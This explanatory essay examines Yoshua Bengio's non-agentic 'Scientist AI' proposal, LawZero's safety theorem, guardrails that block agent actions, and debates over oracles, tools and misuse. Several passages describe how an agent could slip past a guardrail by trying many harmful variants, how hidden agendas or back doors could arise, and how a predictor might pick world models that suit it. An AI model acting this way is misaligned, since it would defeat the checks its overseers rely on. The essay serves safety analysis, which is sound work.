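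P(*Y* | *X*) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(*Y* | *X*, theory).

Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical will kill the fish in a river. Under one theory, which has a weight of 70 per cent, the risk is 1 per cent. Under another, which has a weight of 30 per cent, it is 60 per cent. The machine should answer 18.7 per cent, the weighted average. Ordinary training often lets a network settle on one explanation when others fit the data about as well. A network that settled on the first theory would confidently answer 1 per cent.

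No computer can average over every possible theory, so a neural network has to estimate the result. The world model would generate extra examples to train it, much as a program can use the rules of Go to generate practice games. But the rules of Go are short and known in advance. Bengio's group concedes that this approach has generally worked less well where a machine must first learn how its world works. The group also acknowledges that researchers have so far tried its favoured training methods only on short theories about narrow subjects. If the world model never generates an important theory, that theory gets no weight, and the answer can be confident but wrong despite the averaging. Developers could supply every theory that human scientists have proposed, but this would help only where someone has already proposed the right one.

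Unlike a language model, the machine also has to learn from what people write without repeating their common mistakes. Scientist AI would record each text as the fact that "someone wrote *X*", and treat the truth of *X* as one possible cause, along with the possibility that the author was lying or mistaken. If many independent sources agree, the simplest explanation is often that they are right. If the sources have all copied the same rumour, the machine needs other evidence to detect this.

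### Why it might have no goals

Bengio's group breaks agency down into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness, which means preferring some outcomes to others. They think a system needs all three to pose the dangers that worry them most. Their proposed Scientist AI would have intelligence, but it could only report probabilities, and they give several reasons to expect it to have no goals.

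Scientist AI trains on fixed data, so it could improve its score only by changing its own estimates, whereas a system that learns from rewards in the real world can earn more of them by changing the world. Scientist AI would never be rewarded for a forecast that came true because people had read it.

The designers also want every question to have exactly one correct probability, given the data and the weights, so that the machine cannot slant its answer towards some outcome. This fails when the question assumes something impossible. P(*Y* | *X*) is the probability of *X* and *Y* together divided by the probability of *X*. If *X* cannot happen, that is zero divided by zero, so no single answer is correct. The group therefore wants the system to reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises. This limits another precaution, asking the machine to suppose that its answer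 will influence no one. If that supposition conflicts too sharply with the data, the question again has no single correct answer.

The machine would also keep no memory between questions, much as Bostrom had advised for oracles.

Finally, a theory with a hidden agenda would get less weight because describing the agenda would take extra bits. This is a good argument against an elaborate agenda that doesn't help explain the data. But the data describe a world full of people with plans, so any good world model must already be able to represent agents, and adding one more might take few bits. The group says this threat needs more research.

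### What Scientist AI would be for

The group's first proposed use is scientific research. Scientist AI would suggest experiments that are likely to tell competing theories apart, and humans would carry them out. When two theories are equally likely, an experiment gives no information about which is right if both predict the same result, and one bit if they predict opposite results with certainty. Scientist AI could look for the second type of experiment without wanting either theory to be right.

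Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the probability that the action breaks a safety rule under any plausible reading of the rule, and the system would block the action if that probability exceeded some limit. Developers could start by adapting an existing language model for this job. In the longer run, the group wants to train Scientist AI from scratch, because a model that has learned to imitate people may also have picked up their drives.

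The third use is to help researchers find out whether and how anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. This resembles Bostrom's 2005 plan. The group would not trust an agent with this job because the agent might recommend code with a back door that nobody could find.

Two of these uses assume that somebody will build agents anyway, so Scientist AI is partly an alternative to agents and partly a component for making them safer.

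### LawZero

On 3 June 2025 Bengio announced LawZero, a nonprofit to develop the design. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* put LawZero's funding at $30 million and its team at over a dozen researchers. The backers included Jaan Tallinn, who had warned Karnofsky in 2011 that somebody could easily turn a predictor into an agent. LawZero planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading systems.

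Bengio's confidence grew over the next few months. In an interview reported in Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he said he had felt desperate three years earlier but was now very convinced that people could build AI without hidden goals. He credited a line of research rather than a single discovery.

In July 2026, LawZero published a long mathematical version of the argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the predictor "disinterested" because it should have no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about. They point out that earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed, whereas they want to train one that is unlikely to develop preferences at all. In 2012, Karnofsky had made a similar complaint about the agent in a box.

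The proposals' main requirement is that developers must not reward, rank or select predictors because of what happens after people use the answers. This rules out training on users' approval. A developer with two finished versions also may not keep one because it led to better results in use, although the developer may add observations from that use to the data for a later version. Most companies would find this hard to accept, because they normally keep the product their customers prefer.

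A separate program would check each answer before releasing it. For a harmful event *H*, which humans must define, it calculates how much releasing the answer would raise the risk:

Δ = logit P(*H* | answer released) − logit P(*H* | answer withheld),

where logit *p* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If release would raise the risk from 1 to 2 per cent, Δ is about 0.70, and a program with a limit of 0.5 would withhold the answer. It would release an answer that adds only 0.05, which takes the risk from 1 per cent to about 1.05. But if a hundred such answers simply added up, the risk would reach 60 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore also have to assume that a whole series of answers stays within an overall limit, because the rule for single answers does not guarantee it.

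They call a predictor dangerous if its answers exceed this overall limit in spite of the check. Their central theorem says that at any point in training

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*.

The predictors that could exist before training are grouped by how far their answers are from the correct probabilities, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any group. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

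They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many mistakes in the same direction. In one example, the predictor monitors a mental-health chatbot, and for 100 users to suffer lasting harm, it would have to misjudge 100 crucial moments in each user's conversations. If each mistake had a 1 per cent chance and all were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem does not assume independence, and that figure is only an illustration. But mistakes often have a common cause. If one predictor in a million has a blind spot that makes it misjudge all 10,000 moments in the same way, *R* is at least one in a million, however many conversations there are. Nobody can directly calculate *R* or *C*. Testers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but finding none would not prove the claim.

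LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, calls the chance of a dangerous system "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. Given these conditions, the proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether the conditions hold.

The theorem also covers only dangers that arise inside the predictor. If an agent deliberately looks for the guardrail's mistakes, harm no longer depends on those mistakes lining up by accident. If the guardrail misses one harmful action in a thousand, an agent that proposes 1,000 harmful variants will get at least one past it about 63 per cent of the time, assuming the misses are independent. Bengio and colleagues leave such attacks for later work, along with misuse and groups of interacting predictors.

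Their treatment of two older problems is more convincing. When several forecasts would each come true, as with the bank that fails if people expect it to, separate code would choose between them by rules that people can inspect. It might choose the forecast that the bank will survive, because that one leads to less harm. The second problem is one Yudkowsky raised in 2008, when he argued that designers could not easily define a forbidden effect. Bengio and colleagues agree that a definition of *H* that could withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They reply that their own definition can be imperfect, because it controls only the check on answers and the predictor has no incentive to look for loopholes in it. That reply works for the predictor by itself, but not for an agent that is trying to get past the guardrail.

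The paper lists requirements for the program that would sort claims from facts, but it doesn't give a finished design, and it leaves tests of the main assumptions to future work. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero called essential to training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. Much of the large-scale work was therefore probably still to be done.

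### Aguirre's case for tools

Bengio wanted to show that developers could build a powerful system without goals. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute (another LawZero backer), was more concerned with what society should allow. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. He wants people to build tools instead.

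His category of tools includes more than oracles. A self-driving car can act by itself and still be a tool if it only drives. AlphaFold can be superhuman because it does only one job, and a question-answerer can be both general and very intelligent if it does nothing without a request. Bengio's group agrees that narrow agents may be safe enough, but warns that several might collude.

Aguirre relies mainly on law to keep the three properties apart. He proposes limits on the computing power used for AI systems and stricter liability for developers who combine all three properties. These measures address a weakness of Bengio's proposal, which can make one developer's system safer but cannot stop another developer from building an agent.

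Autonomy is easier to add afterwards than generality or intelligence. A short program can turn a general and highly intelligent question-answerer into an agent. Rules that applied only to finished agents would therefore come into force too late, and regulators would also have to watch the most capable tools closely. A narrow system such as AlphaFold is safer, because adding such a program would not make it general.

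### Does following advice create an agent?

In a LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one reader argued that a system is an agent if people carry out the experiments it suggests or act on its advice in any way. Another replied that whether a system is an agent depends on how developers train it, not on what users do with it. A third thought the model might not be an agent by itself but might be one when combined with a way of using it.

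The strongest defence of oracles in the thread starts from the claim that a powerful agent is dangerous because its outputs are the ones that will cause a certain outcome, even if people try to prevent it. Those outputs therefore depend on how people will react, while an oracle's depend on something like truth. Suppose a manager always does the opposite of what a machine recommends. An agent that aims to close his factory would advise him to keep it open. An oracle asked about last year's losses would give him the same figure it would give anyone else.

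This refutes the claim that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system once people act on its answers. The defender set aside self-fulfilling forecasts, and the defence is also weaker when someone asks for a plan. The question "What code should I put in my robot to make the most money?" may have a true answer, but that answer is code selected for its effects. A reader raised a nearly identical case and pointed out that many people want to use oracles in obvious ways like this.

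The defender found a printed plan much less worrying than a system that keeps acting and observing the results. This is partly right, because a printed plan cannot change when people resist it, but a good enough plan would allow for their resistance in advance. Scientist AI avoids part of the problem by giving probabilities for answers instead of choosing a plan, though a user could still write a "master" program of the kind Tallinn described. The objection is therefore more about users than the design. Designers can make such use harder, and Bengio's group proposes having another copy of Scientist AI check for it.

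Other objections in the thread do concern the design. One critic thought Bengio's group drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. The critic gave the example of a program trained only to rate chess moves, which would become a player, without any internal change, as soon as someone made its top-rated move. A defender accepted that agency comes in degrees. His example of one extreme was a system trained for years to raise a company's share price, with many actions and observations every second. The other extreme was a system whose score depends only on its outputs and not on what they cause. He admitted that the second system might turn out to be an agent by accident, but saw no reason to think this was as likely as with the first.

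The critic agreed with the direction but expected the precautions to fail against superhuman systems. A machine that has learned to predict liars might use that knowledge in its own answers. Several world models might also fit all the data, and a machine could choose the one whose answers suited it. Averaging over all such models removes that choice in theory, but a neural network only approximates the average, so the critic's worry still applies to the remaining errors.

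### Users and rivals

Even an oracle that works perfectly gives its users power. In his April 2025 talk *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argued that many people dismiss the dangers of superintelligence because they find a rogue machine implausible. He thinks the more basic danger is the knowledge itself, since a deep understanding of the world helps people do harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to much of modern medicine and electronics, and also to nuclear weapons.

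Nielsen was discussing superintelligence in general, including machines that can act, but his argument also applies to oracles. Armstrong had favoured oracles partly because even groups with opposed values would all want accurate answers from one. Nielsen's argument turns this advantage into a problem. He observes that understanding reality is a clear goal, while people disagree about which truths are too dangerous to share. He concludes that unrestricted systems will be easier to build than restricted ones, and that other people can remove the restrictions that careful developers add.

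One reply to concerns about misuse is that institutions have usually dealt with dangerous inventions as they appeared. Nielsen accepts that this will work for a while, but doubts that institutions can keep up if abilities improve suddenly. Scientist AI could refuse dangerous questions, but only for as long as its owners leave the guardrail in place. Infobae reports Bengio's view that even a safe method needs strong governance, because the wrong people could misuse it. Making an oracle more honest does not solve this problem, and more accurate answers could make misuse worse.

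Gwern had argued that agents would outcompete tools. A commenter in the LessWrong thread worried that, if agency helps a system become capable, a non-agent might need more computing power to reach the same ability, for example at finding a cure for cancer. The extra computing power might itself make agency more likely, which would offset some of the safety gained by building a non-agent. The commenter did not know which effect would be larger and thought it might take experiments to find out.

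Bengio's group hopes that its method will need less real-world data than current systems, but has not shown this with a system of comparable size. Scientist AI could succeed even if companies kept selling agents, because it could serve as a guardrail for them instead of a replacement. The guardrail would still be expensive. Bengio says it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so a company would have to pay for a second system at least as capable as the first, mainly to block some of the first system's actions.

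Bengio admits that most leading laboratories are still focusing on agents, under pressure to make money quickly and cut costs. In a CBS News interview, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he therefore also called for a slowdown in which companies, governments and the laboratories' employees would stop developing ever more capable systems, giving slower and safer designs some time to catch up.
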